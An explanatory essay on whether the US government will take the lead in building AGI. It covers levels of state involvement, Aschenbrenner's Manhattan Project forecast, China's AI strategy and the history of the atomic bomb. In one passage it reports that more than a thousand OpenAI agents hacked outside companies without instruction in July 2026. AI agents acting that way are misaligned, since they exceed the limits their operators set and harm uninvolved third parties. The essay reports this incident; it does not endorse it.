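# Will the US government take the lead in building AGI?

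## What does the prediction say, and what would count as the government leading?

Some researchers and commentators predict that the US government will take over the lead in building artificial general intelligence (AGI) from private companies as evidence grows that AGI is feasible, much as it took charge of building the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a bold version of this prediction in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*: "one way or another, the USG will be at the helm." Others expect companies to keep the lead under closer supervision, and still others think a small team could reach AGI before any government has organized itself. They disagree partly about what will happen and partly about what counts as the government leading.

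### The terms, and who builds frontier AI today

AGI means an AI system at least as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions differ in detail. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas. *Will the US government control the first AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus that also requires the system, given a suitable robot, to assemble a scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. The choice of definition affects the prediction because a stricter one would be met later, giving the government more time to act.

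Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean an AI system far more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. In the United States the word now has a second, official meaning. In September 2026, President Trump signed an order directing the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" wherever it would have written "artificial intelligence", which conflicts with the researchers' usage (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). On present evidence, a federal "super intelligence" program is an ordinary AI program. For example, the awards in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) pay for things like software that designs rugged microchips and maps geothermal reservoirs. Some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand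 causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well, which for frontier models takes very large clusters of specialized chips. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The Effective Altruism Forum essay cites an estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $780 million.

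In December 2026 the American frontier developers are all companies, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the lead. As far as the public record shows, the US government trains no frontier models. The closest case is Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific computing that the Department of Energy announced in July with a small developer, Arcee AI (2026). The department's scientists supply research materials, define the tasks and check the results, while Arcee finds the compute and trains the model. Government laboratories do lead work on specialized models, but these are much smaller projects. Brookhaven National Laboratory, for example, is heading a three-year project to model the electric grid, with an award that ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model* puts at $14.2 million. Scientists in the Energy Department's research program can use frontier models through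 a gateway on its new platform, which FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes. A classified training effort could exist, but at frontier scale it would need quantities of chips and electricity that are hard to hide.

### Three claims that people run together

One claim is that evidence that AGI can be built leads the government to get more involved. Another is that the government will get involved enough to lead. The third is that government leadership would be good. A person can hold any of these without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

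The easiest claim to defend is that government involvement will rise. Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four scenarios in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk from AI. In the scenario closest to the present, "Light-Touch", private developers operate with limited government intervention. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how that could last, and they expect governments to intervene more as AI becomes more important militarily and economically.

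Someone could agree with all of that and still doubt that Washington will ever run the work. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* describes a forecasting session whose participants took roughly this position. They were skeptical of direct government management because AI talent is specialized and dispersed and private firms are entrenched in the lead. They also saw that the companies' security was too weak to keep out foreign spies, which gave the government an obvious role as a security partner. Under that forecast, federal involvement would keep growing without the government ever taking the lead.

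Whether the government should lead is a separate question from whether it will. Barnett and Scher include a US national project among their four scenarios, but they judge it unacceptably dangerous and would prefer an international halt. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the state should take over the AI companies, but this is not a prediction that it will. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

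The claims do influence one another. If officials come to think a government project is desirable, it becomes more likely. Forecasts can also affect what happens. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a report on a forecasting workshop by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns that overconfident talk of an imminent American project could lead other nations to start their own.

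### Six levels of involvement

Governments involve themselves in technologies in many ways that fall short of leading them. Six levels cover most of the ground.

| Level | What the government does | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Buys a product that a company has developed | Federal agencies buy Microsoft's office software |
| Overseer | Sets rules, inspects, and sometimes blocks a release | The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an airliner's design before airlines may fly passengers on it |
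| Funder | Pays for work that others largely steer | The National Institutes of Health give grants to university medical researchers |
| Part-owner | Holds shares in the company | The Treasury held about 61 percent of General Motors after the carmaker's 2009 bankruptcy |
| Director | Sets the goal and commands the resources, while others do much of the work | NASA ran the Apollo program, and the Grumman company built the lunar module |
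| Builder | Does the work itself, with its own organization and staff | The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, built most of its dams with its own workforce |

The US government is involved at several levels at once. The Pentagon buys versions of ChatGPT and Grok (TechRadar, *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'*), and the National Security Agency has a key role in a voluntary program for testing companies' models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Only the director and builder levels count as a government-led project.

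The distinction between director and builder depends mostly on who employs the researchers, and it matters little for the prediction. The Navy owns and operates the Naval Research Laboratory. The Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, but a private partner operates it. The IAPS report treats both as government laboratories, which seems right because Livermore's operator could not decide on its own to stop working on warheads or sell the designs.

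Part-ownership is the difficult level to judge because the size of the government's stake can be a poor guide to its control, as it was at General Motors in 2009. In March, when the federal government was the company's lender and not yet its majority owner, the Obama administration pushed out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner. By the end of July, the Treasury owned most of the company. It helped choose a new board but left the managers to decide which cars to build and what to charge for them.

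Ownership and control could also separate in AI. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) writes that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, and recommends that any such stake carry capped or suspended voting rights. The public would then share in the profits, but the government would have no say over what OpenAI trains. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a president might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industrial supply toward national defense, to channel so much computing hardware to one project that nobody else could attempt a frontier training run. This would not require any company to change hands, but she adds that whether it is feasible is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

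This kind of control, through law, contract or pressure but without ownership, is called soft nationalization. Nationalization proper is the transfer of a company or its assets to the government. Kalash uses the word much more broadly, to include equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchases and national-security vetoes, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. By his definition it has, but such a loose definition makes the prediction true already, even though companies still make all the decisions the prediction is about.

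### The test for a leading role

The government counts as leading if it chooses what is trained, supplies the compute, and controls access to the result.

The government chooses what is trained if it has the authority to start a training run, stop it and set its purpose, even if a company's engineers pick the data and settings. It supplies the compute if it controls most of the chips the project uses, whether it owns, rents or commandeers them. It controls access if it decides who may use the finished model, including whether the company that trained it may sell it.

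Two existing definitions are close to this one but a little looser. The Effective Altruism Forum essay counts the government as in control if it can make at least half of the important decisions on development and deployment. Joint projects with companies can qualify, but ordinary regulation does not. The IAPS report sets two conditions: the government decides whether and when to start and stop training, and it acquires the final model to use as it sees fit. Two of the report's hypothetical cases would not count as government-led projects. In one, the White House receives a daily report on a company's training run and has the power to halt it, but never does, and the company releases the model as it pleases. In the other, a law obliges companies to hand over a copy of any model with militarily important abilities, but officials play no part in the training.

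A combination of the two could count, according to the report, but control of compute also matters. A government with a stop button and a copy of the model would have strong oversight, yet the company would still have the chips, might keep its own copy, and would be the one able to train the next model if relations broke down. At present, companies are helping the government with compute, not the reverse. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing power, model access and other support to the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program of AI for science.

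One published proposal would meet every criterion for the government leading if Washington carried it out in full. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a partnership of the US, its allies and private firms. The partnership would get the most advanced chips first, and perhaps eventually nobody else would get them. Private developers would join it instead of training their own frontier models, reducing the number of such projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes a much more modest prediction, based on a comparison with nuclear technology, that the state will assert control over strategic applications of AI without owning the underlying science. That would give Washington control over some uses of AI without changing who decides what to train, so evidence for this prediction shows only that the government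 is becoming more involved, not that it is leading.

### What would confirm or refute the prediction

The prediction comes true if the first AGI comes from a project in which federal officials direct the training, control most of the compute and decide who may use the system. The researchers could still work for OpenAI or Google. The government would not have to seize a company, which participants in the IAPS workshop thought was one of the less likely routes. The eleven participants, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, gave an average probability of 34 percent that a government-led project would build the first AI meeting the workshop's threshold, assuming that someone builds it in the US by 2035. Of those 34 percentage points, they assigned 14 to a government-led consortium of laboratories, 9 to a single willing contractor, 4 to a government laboratory, 4 to nationalizing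 a company midway through the work and 3 to legal compulsion. The average 90 percent interval around the total was wide, from 11 to 61 percent. The workshop did not ask about compute, so the probability should be somewhat lower under the stricter test used here, which requires the government to control most of it.

The prediction fails if a company or a small group trains the first AGI on compute that it controls and decides for itself whom to serve, even if federal agencies tested the system beforehand, bought thousands of licenses and held shares in the developer. It also fails if another country builds AGI first, or if the US government takes charge only after the system exists. A mixed outcome should count as only partial confirmation, for example if a company picks its own research direction but uses chips under federal command and needs permission to release anything.

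People will probably argue about when AGI arrived, or whether it has. The IAPS workshop avoided some of that trouble by using a narrower threshold, an AI system that makes leading teams ten times faster at research on AI algorithms and designs. In principle, one could test this by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the work without knowing which teams had the system. According to the report, nobody may ever run the experiment, in which case a panel of experts would have to decide.

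Some evidence will come in sooner. Government leadership would look more likely if a federal order set the aim of a company's next training run, Congress funded a frontier-scale cluster reserved for a government project, or a contract gave the government the final say over a model's release. More testing agreements, larger software purchases and passive shareholdings would be weak evidence, because we would expect them whether the government was on its way to taking over or companies were going to keep the lead under closer supervision.

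## Why would evidence that AGI is feasible bring the government in?

The US government has known for decades that some researchers hope to build AGI, and for most of that time it did little in response. Anyone who expects it to take the lead has to explain what new evidence would change its behavior, and why the government would go that far.

### A demonstration that convinces outsiders

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, gave an early answer in a 2011 interview, when he spoke of an "AGI Sputnik moment". The name refers to the Soviet satellite that showed the American public in 1957 that spaceflight was possible. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) defines such a moment as an achievement that makes the public and policymakers see useful human-level AGI as possible in the short to medium term.

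LessWrong's wiki entry *AGI Sputnik Moment* defines the term as an event that convinces nonspecialists that AGI is feasible. According to the entry, the analogy does not imply government funding, although Sputnik itself led to years of public spending in the United States and the Soviet Union. Goertzel hoped such a moment would bring money to OpenCog, his own AGI project. The entry also counts Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov as a Sputnik moment for narrow AI. No federal crash program followed that match, so convincing the public cannot be enough to bring the government in.

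Goertzel and Pitt expected governments to struggle to stop AGI. Once it looked feasible, they argued, some nations might ban it while others pursued its benefits, and technology would advance faster than diplomacy. Violations of a ban would also be harder to detect than nuclear tests. Goertzel and Pitt allowed that states might have time to negotiate treaties if the demonstration proved misleading and progress stalled. Their argument is about bans, but it also gives a state that cannot stop AGI abroad a reason to want its own.

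### Surface area and the runway

A government could be convinced that AGI is coming and still have no useful way to spend money on it. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, tried to describe when that changes. They begin with the "surface area" of a research problem, meaning how far people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. Hiring thousands more researchers does little good when the surface area is small, because each breakthrough has to wait for the one before it. More money speeds up the research once the surface area is large enough for many teams to work in parallel.

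They argue that if the United States had spent 40 percent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935. Physicists had not yet broken the problem into jobs like enriching uranium or designing explosive lenses, as they had by 1942, so nobody would have known what to spend the money on.

Levin and Maas call the equivalent stage for AGI the runway, when the main theoretical breakthroughs have been made and the remaining questions are clear enough for a massively funded engineering project to finish the job within several years. A state that takes this opportunity "sprints", which they define roughly as using 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. The aim would be to compress a decade or more of work into about three and a half years, as in the Manhattan Project, or at most eight, as in Apollo. A sprint could consist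 of secret support for private companies at many sites instead of gathering scientists in one place, so the government might fund even a full sprint without directing it.

In 2020 they saw three possibilities:

- **The field is approaching the runway.** Important discoveries about intelligence are still missing, but they will come and a sprint will then be possible. Levin and Maas thought this the most likely case.
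- **The field is already on the runway.** Existing methods would reach AGI with enough extra parameters, data and compute. A state could then overtake OpenAI by outspending it, and either no state had noticed or one had secretly begun.
- **There is no runway.** A single cheap and unpredictable insight turns existing hardware and software into AGI. The research never passes through a stage at which a state's billions would help much.

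They thought the last case would be surprising, because the closest precedents, including the atomic bomb, the moon landing and the Human Genome Project, all took large-scale engineering. But somebody chose to fund each of those projects on a large scale, so they are poor evidence about problems that a few people solved with a new idea.

A government will also act on its belief about whether AGI is feasible yet, and that belief may be wrong in either direction. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, even though the science was nowhere near ready. Levin and Maas say people would now call the initiative's goal AGI.

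### What the six signals look like now

Levin and Maas proposed six signs that a runway is near. The first is a list of sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian says American labs largely agree on a route, which is to automate AI research, starting with coding, and have the resulting systems build their successors. This route is not a full roadmap because it leaves much of the later work for the AI systems to figure out.

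Another sign is a known "production function", a formula for how much performance a given amount of data, compute or training time will produce. Developers' scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, training data and compute, provide part of this formula, but it may not extend all the way to AGI. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a research paper for a congressional advisory commission on China, points out that each generation of models has needed more compute for smaller gains.

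Capital intensiveness is the share of progress that comes from things money can buy rather than from unpredictable discoveries. It has increased enormously since 2020. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google put at least $350 billion into AI capital spending in 2025. Another sign is the behavior of key actors. In 2020 no AI lab had secured multibillion-dollar annual funding, and Levin and Maas took this as evidence that the field had not reached the runway. By the same reasoning, today's spending is strong evidence that companies think they are on it or close.

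The other two signs are parallelism (several ways around each bottleneck) and fast feedback. How quickly feedback comes depends on which theory of AGI is right. A lab can test a coding agent quickly, but many of the Chinese scientists Qian discusses think that AGI must learn through a body in the physical world, and Levin and Maas single out lengthy real-world training as a limit on how fast a sprint can go. If those scientists are right, the runway could be much further off than American spending suggests.

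The signs suggest that the field is on or near a runway, but they also undermine part of the original argument. Levin and Maas thought the private sector couldn't afford a sprint, which would have made the state necessary. Companies now spend several times the annual budget that Levin and Maas had in mind for a state. An official who accepts all the evidence could reasonably conclude that the sprint is already happening and doesn't need the federal government to direct it.

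### Why two states might both sprint

Levin and Maas imagine states repeatedly asking whether any amount of money would let them sprint to AGI. While the answer is no, a sprint would cost a fortune and achieve nothing, so states can easily hold back. One or two theoretical breakthroughs could change the answer to yes, even if research had been progressing gradually until then. Each state would also realize that its rival could have reached the same answer.

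They compare the result to a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. They give no payoffs, but the ranks below produce the game they describe. State A's rank comes first, and the ranks run from 4 for a state's best outcome to 1 for its worst.

| | State B holds back | State B sprints |
|---|---|---|
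| **State A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A sprints** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by sprinting whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by sprinting instead of 3, and if B sprints, A gets 2 instead of 1. B faces the same choice, so both sprint and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

The result depends on the ranks, which assume that getting AGI alone is better than shared restraint and that coming second is the worst outcome. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the common belief in Washington that whoever gets to AGI first wins a permanent advantage. If the loser could catch up within months, coming second would be much less bad. A race might also be worse than losing, for example if haste made it likely that both states would lose control of their systems. In that case, the 1s and 2s in the table would be swapped, and a state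 whose rival is sprinting would do better to hold back.

Suppose instead that each state prefers shared restraint to having AGI alone. Its best choice then depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to sprint. Shared restraint is now worth 4 and a solo sprint 3, with the other ranks as in the table. Treat the ranks as amounts, and let *p* be the probability that the rival sprints. Sprinting is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*, and holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. Sprinting is better only if *p* is above one half.

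In Levin and Maas's account, states reason that "if we can sprint to AGI, so can the other side". This reasoning fits this second game better than the prisoner's dilemma, where sprinting is the best choice whatever the other side does. It also makes the facts about China much more important.

The table is also limited as a forecast of what the US government will do because its players are all states. If the government holds back in 2026, American companies will still keep developing AI. The payoffs may explain why officials want an American developer to build AGI first, but they give officials no reason to run the work themselves.

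### Aschenbrenner's chain of events

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicts that leaps in capability will produce the first terrifying demonstrations, such as AI helping novices make bioweapons or hacking critical systems on its own. He expects leading scientists, executives and officials to come to agree that AGI is close, and officials to then see it as a decisive military technology. A large Chinese effort or the discovery of Chinese spies in American labs might add to their alarm. He thinks officials will then find it unacceptable to leave AGI to startups, and a government project will follow.

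He compares the speed of this change to that of the Covid response. In late February 2020 few people in authority seemed to take the virus seriously. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. He expects the response to AGI to be similarly late and clumsy, but just as large.

His dates overlap, and he gave them loosely:

| Date he gave | What he expected |
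|---|---|
| "By 2025/2026 or so" | Shocking leaps in capability; AI earns big tech companies over $100 billion a year and beats PhDs at raw problem-solving |
| "Somewhere around 26/27 or so" | The mood in Washington turns somber, and officials ask whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project |
| "By late 26/27/28" | The project is underway, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location |
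| "By 2027/28" | Developers have models trained on clusters of $100 billion or more, and AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office work widely |
| "By 27/28" | Some form of government AGI project exists, and the "endgame" begins |
| "By 28/29" | An intelligence explosion is underway, with AI rapidly improving AI |
| "By 2030" | Superintelligence |

The window for the project itself stays open until the end of 2028, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong.

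Aschenbrenner calls the project inevitable and says the open question is when it will start. That is more confidence than a five-stage chain of events can easily justify. If each stage had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have only a 33 percent chance of happening. The government could also take the lead for another reason, such as a spy scandal that alarmed Congress before scientists agreed AGI was feasible. But these other routes would have to be very likely to raise the overall chance from 33 percent to near certainty.

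He thinks the project could take different forms. The labs might agree to merge more or less voluntarily, or form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. He compares the labs' relationship with the government to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Lockheed builds fighters to the Pentagon's requirements and needs the US government's permission to sell them abroad. A similar deal for AGI could count as government leadership if the government also commanded most of the compute, but ordering a finished model would not.

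### A Manhattan Project on paper

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays came out, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended something similar. The USCC, which later published Luong's paper, advises Congress on the security implications of trade and economic ties with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, dated November 19, was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

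The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This is closer to what most researchers call superintelligence.

The recommendation's specific proposals were less dramatic than its name. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the money to pay for them. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the top priority in the system that moves defense orders ahead of other customers' orders. The recommendation left open whether the contracts would put federal officials in charge of training or pay companies to do what they already planned.

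The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication on AI and geopolitics, said the same day that the Commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". The timing supports part of this complaint. Rivalry with China was apparently enough for the Commission to recommend the program before any AI system had given Washington anything like the terrifying demonstration in Aschenbrenner's account.

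It was not enough to get the program built, and the US-China Commission's own priorities changed. In November 2025, its top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

### What officials take from the evidence

Events in the summer and fall of 2026 partly tested Aschenbrenner's chain. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, recounts the main ones. In July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies without being told to. Over 1,300 employees of frontier developers then signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower gains in capability, and within days Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had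 joined his call.

The leap in capability and the alarming demonstration both happened, and many of the people closest to the technology agreed that it was serious. But the AI developers mostly asked for a slower pace, whereas the physicists who alerted Roosevelt to the atomic bomb wanted the government to speed the work up. A consensus that AGI is near can lead to either request, and a call for restraint does not obviously lead to a crash program.

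Officials also asked whose interests the warnings served. In September President Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. An editorial in China's official China Daily called the American executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. These reactions show that technical evidence reaches politicians mixed up with commercial and national interests, especially when the people presenting it run the companies that would gain or lose. They don't show that either government privately dismissed the danger.

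Firsthand experience with the models matters too. Some engineers at top Chinese labs told Mint that the technology was too young for an existential threat to feel close. Qian, quoted in the same article, suggested that people at American labs may have seen more dangerous behavior because their models are more advanced. Officials have less contact with the models than either group, so a classified demonstration for the president might do more to change federal policy than a year of published results, and outsiders would have trouble predicting it.

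### Does China have a rival project?

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* notes that the American story of a race to AGI depends on China also sprinting toward it. The evidence that China is doing so has become stronger since the Commission's report. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes AGI as a top priority in the Communist Party's increasingly centralized technology planning. Beijing's city government and the national science ministry have backed an institute for general AI since 2020. According to Qian, Zheng Nanning, a professor who sees AGI as machines that can act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi Jinping.

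China's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, includes a commitment to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, which made earlier uses ambiguous. Qian argues that it means AGI here, because the plan lists general-purpose models separately.

The Chinese state also funds AI heavily. Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek account of New York Times reporting, gives an estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The government and state banks committed hundreds of billions more in 2025.

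But most of this effort is aimed at practical applications, which the Chinese leadership puts ahead of AGI, according to the same account. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and points out that the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. AI is also just one of many technologies in the plans for 2026 to 2030. Kumari's *Beyond AI* lists others, including quantum computing, brain-computer interfaces and nuclear fusion. The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, found "no signs" of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI.

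Luong's paper, from the same Commission that recommended the American project, describes a Chinese strategy of spreading AI through the economy and improving it through use, rather than centering on a single breakthrough model. She leaves open whether Beijing prefers this strategy or adopted it because of a chip shortage, which shows in both investment and training compute. China's major cloud companies made under $40 billion in capital investments in 2025 by one estimate she cites, though another put the country's total at $98 billion. The largest American training run in her comparison, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times the compute of the largest Chinese one, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

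Most Chinese labs also publish their models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run them. Beijing would be unlikely to allow this if it expected one of those models to become a decisive weapon. DigiChina's *Forum* on the Five-Year Plan explains that Beijing is taking more control over where developers build computing capacity, but the stated purpose is to stop local governments from wasting money on data centers. Public evidence suggests that the Chinese state funds AI generously and oversees it strictly, but does not direct a frontier AGI project.

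This could change quickly, and outsiders might miss it. Qian warns against judging Chinese ambitions by how often officials mention AGI. A state-backed Shanghai lab announced in 2025 that its system had found over 100 new neural network architectures in two days. The company MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The lab called its system a "self-evolving closed loop", but neither it nor MiniMax mentioned recursive self-improvement, the American labs' term for AI that improves itself without human help. Qian writes that, by most technical readings, both are trying to achieve it. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), Chinese lab leaders were talking openly about self-improvement by November.

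The same post reports two developments that fit poorly with a simple race. On November 16 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". Four days later, after meeting Xi, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Neither amounts to a treaty, and the journal did not call for a slowdown. Still, leaders who keep meeting are playing a repeated game, and even weak guardrails give each side some information about the other.

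American officials' belief that China had an AGI project would be enough for Washington to act. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, although the German effort turned out to be small. The evidence on China therefore weakens the argument for racing more than it weakens the prediction that there will be a race.

### From urgency to control, or only to oversight

Officials can be very alarmed and still leave the companies in charge. After the July hacking and the calls for a slower pace, Trump brought the developers to the White House. According to Townhall, they agreed to let third-party evaluators work inside their labs, among other obligations. Much of this oversight is done by people who do not work for the government.

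Dramatic language from officials has not led to government control. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, but companies still chose what to train. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the government under both Biden and Trump as the companies' "chief enabler". A government that believes it is in a race, and that its companies are winning, has a reason to help them and not interfere.

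In October, the Italian commentary *Trump, mossa strategica* in Il Giornale compared Trump's new Super Intelligence Force to the Manhattan Project because he had put the director of national intelligence in charge of it. The comparison is apt in that AI policy has moved into the national security apparatus. But Roosevelt assigned the Army to build a weapon, while the force coordinates policy toward companies that build AI.

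Aschenbrenner thinks regulation could be enough if AI developed slowly, but not during an intelligence explosion, when the situation would change every week. Officials might have to decide whether to delay a training run for three months because of ambiguous safety results, while intelligence agencies reported that China had stolen the model and was racing ahead. Someone would need the authority to make that decision for the whole country, and he doubts that the public would leave it to the CEO of an AI company.

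This is a good reason to expect the government to want more power in a crisis, but the power to stop a run, which an overseer can have, would cover much of what he describes. The government would need to direct the work itself only if stopping seemed too dangerous and officials did not trust the companies to continue on their own. How dangerous stopping seems depends largely on what China is doing, or on what officials think it is doing.

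Aschenbrenner's strongest claim is that federal officials would step in if a lab developed superintelligence tomorrow, and they very likely would. But a company would already have built AGI by then, so the prediction that the government would lead the work would have failed. Evidence strong enough to settle the argument in Washington may not arrive until AGI is nearly built.

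## What did governments do when earlier technologies became feasible?

People who expect a government AGI project, such as Aschenbrenner, usually have the atomic bomb in mind. It is a good first case because the records show what scientists told officials and when, and what the officials did next. But governments have responded very differently to other promising technologies.

### The atomic bomb

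In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium atoms broke roughly in half when neutrons hit them. This process, fission, released a great deal of energy and more neutrons, which might split further atoms in a chain reaction. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official Department of Energy history, describes how slowly the US government responded.

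Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939, warning that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that Germany was probably supporting the research. Roosevelt learned of the letter only in October, from the economist Alexander Sachs. He was noncommittal at first and worried about funding, but Sachs persuaded him at breakfast the next morning. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee, and in February 1940 the government spent its first $6,000, on materials for Enrico Fermi's experiments at Columbia University.

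The sum was small, but the scientists didn't expect much either. In 1939 Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb." He was trying to build a pile, an early reactor made of uranium and graphite, which might power a ship but would be far too big to drop from an airplane. A bomb needed uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and a single 1940 spectrometer would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram. Private foundations paid for most of the research in those two years.

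In 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's new wartime science organization, asked the National Academy of Sciences whether uranium would be useful in a war that might start soon. The Academy's panel reported in May that a bomb would take until at least 1945. In a second report, on July 11, the panel supported more research but promised no immediate applications, and both reports disappointed Bush.

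Three days later Bush received a draft report from Britain's MAUD Committee. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, and that a bomb of that size would fit in existing aircraft and could be ready in about two years. He took the findings to Roosevelt on October 9. The president told him to move as fast as possible on research but to come back before starting production. A third Academy report confirmed the main British conclusions in November.

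Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. On December 16 a meeting of senior officials approved a new structure for work on the bomb, under which a small group that included the vice president and the secretary of war set policy. Roosevelt returned Bush's report on January 19, 1942, with a handwritten "OK". He approved pilot plants that June and full-scale production plants on December 28, with an initial $500 million. The first bomb exploded in a test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945.

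Accounts differ on when the full-scale effort began. *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy* dates Roosevelt's authorization to December 6, 1941, the day before Pearl Harbor. The Energy Department's chronology puts his approval of production in January 1942. According to the department's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*, no single decision created the project, which seems the best reading. Research became a weapons program in December 1941, but the money for factories came a year later.

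### Which evidence moved officials

Einstein's letter led to the creation of a committee. In early 1941 the physicist Ernest Lawrence pressed for faster work, while chemists in his laboratory were showing that plutonium could fission too, and this led to more research grants. The MAUD report got Bush a meeting with the president to present a proposal for a bomb. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes this influence to the report's specific plans and its scientists' high credibility with Bush, his deputy James Conant and Roosevelt.

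The US National Academy of Sciences panel correctly forecast that a bomb would come no earlier than 1945. The British MAUD report was about two years too optimistic and dismissed plutonium, the material in the first bomb that worked. The American report that supported the British put the cost of separating enough uranium at $50 million to $100 million, while the whole project cost more than $2 billion. But the MAUD report was right that a bomb could be small enough to use as a weapon, and it gave officials a plan to fund with a date that fell within the war. If officials treat AGI the same way, a credible and optimistic plan could influence them more than a careful timeline.

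It is hard to say how much effect the report would have had without the attack on Pearl Harbor. Before the attack, Roosevelt had allowed only research, and six weeks after it he let the project go ahead. The Nuclear Museum calls large-scale work "a foregone conclusion" once the United States was at war. Had the country stayed at peace, the report might have led only to a bigger research program.

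Officials also committed enormous resources before they had the best technical proof. On December 1, 1942, General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building plutonium production reactors. Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day. Still, about 37 months passed between the discovery of fission and Roosevelt's approval of the bomb project, nearly as long as the 42 months from his approval to the first bomb test.

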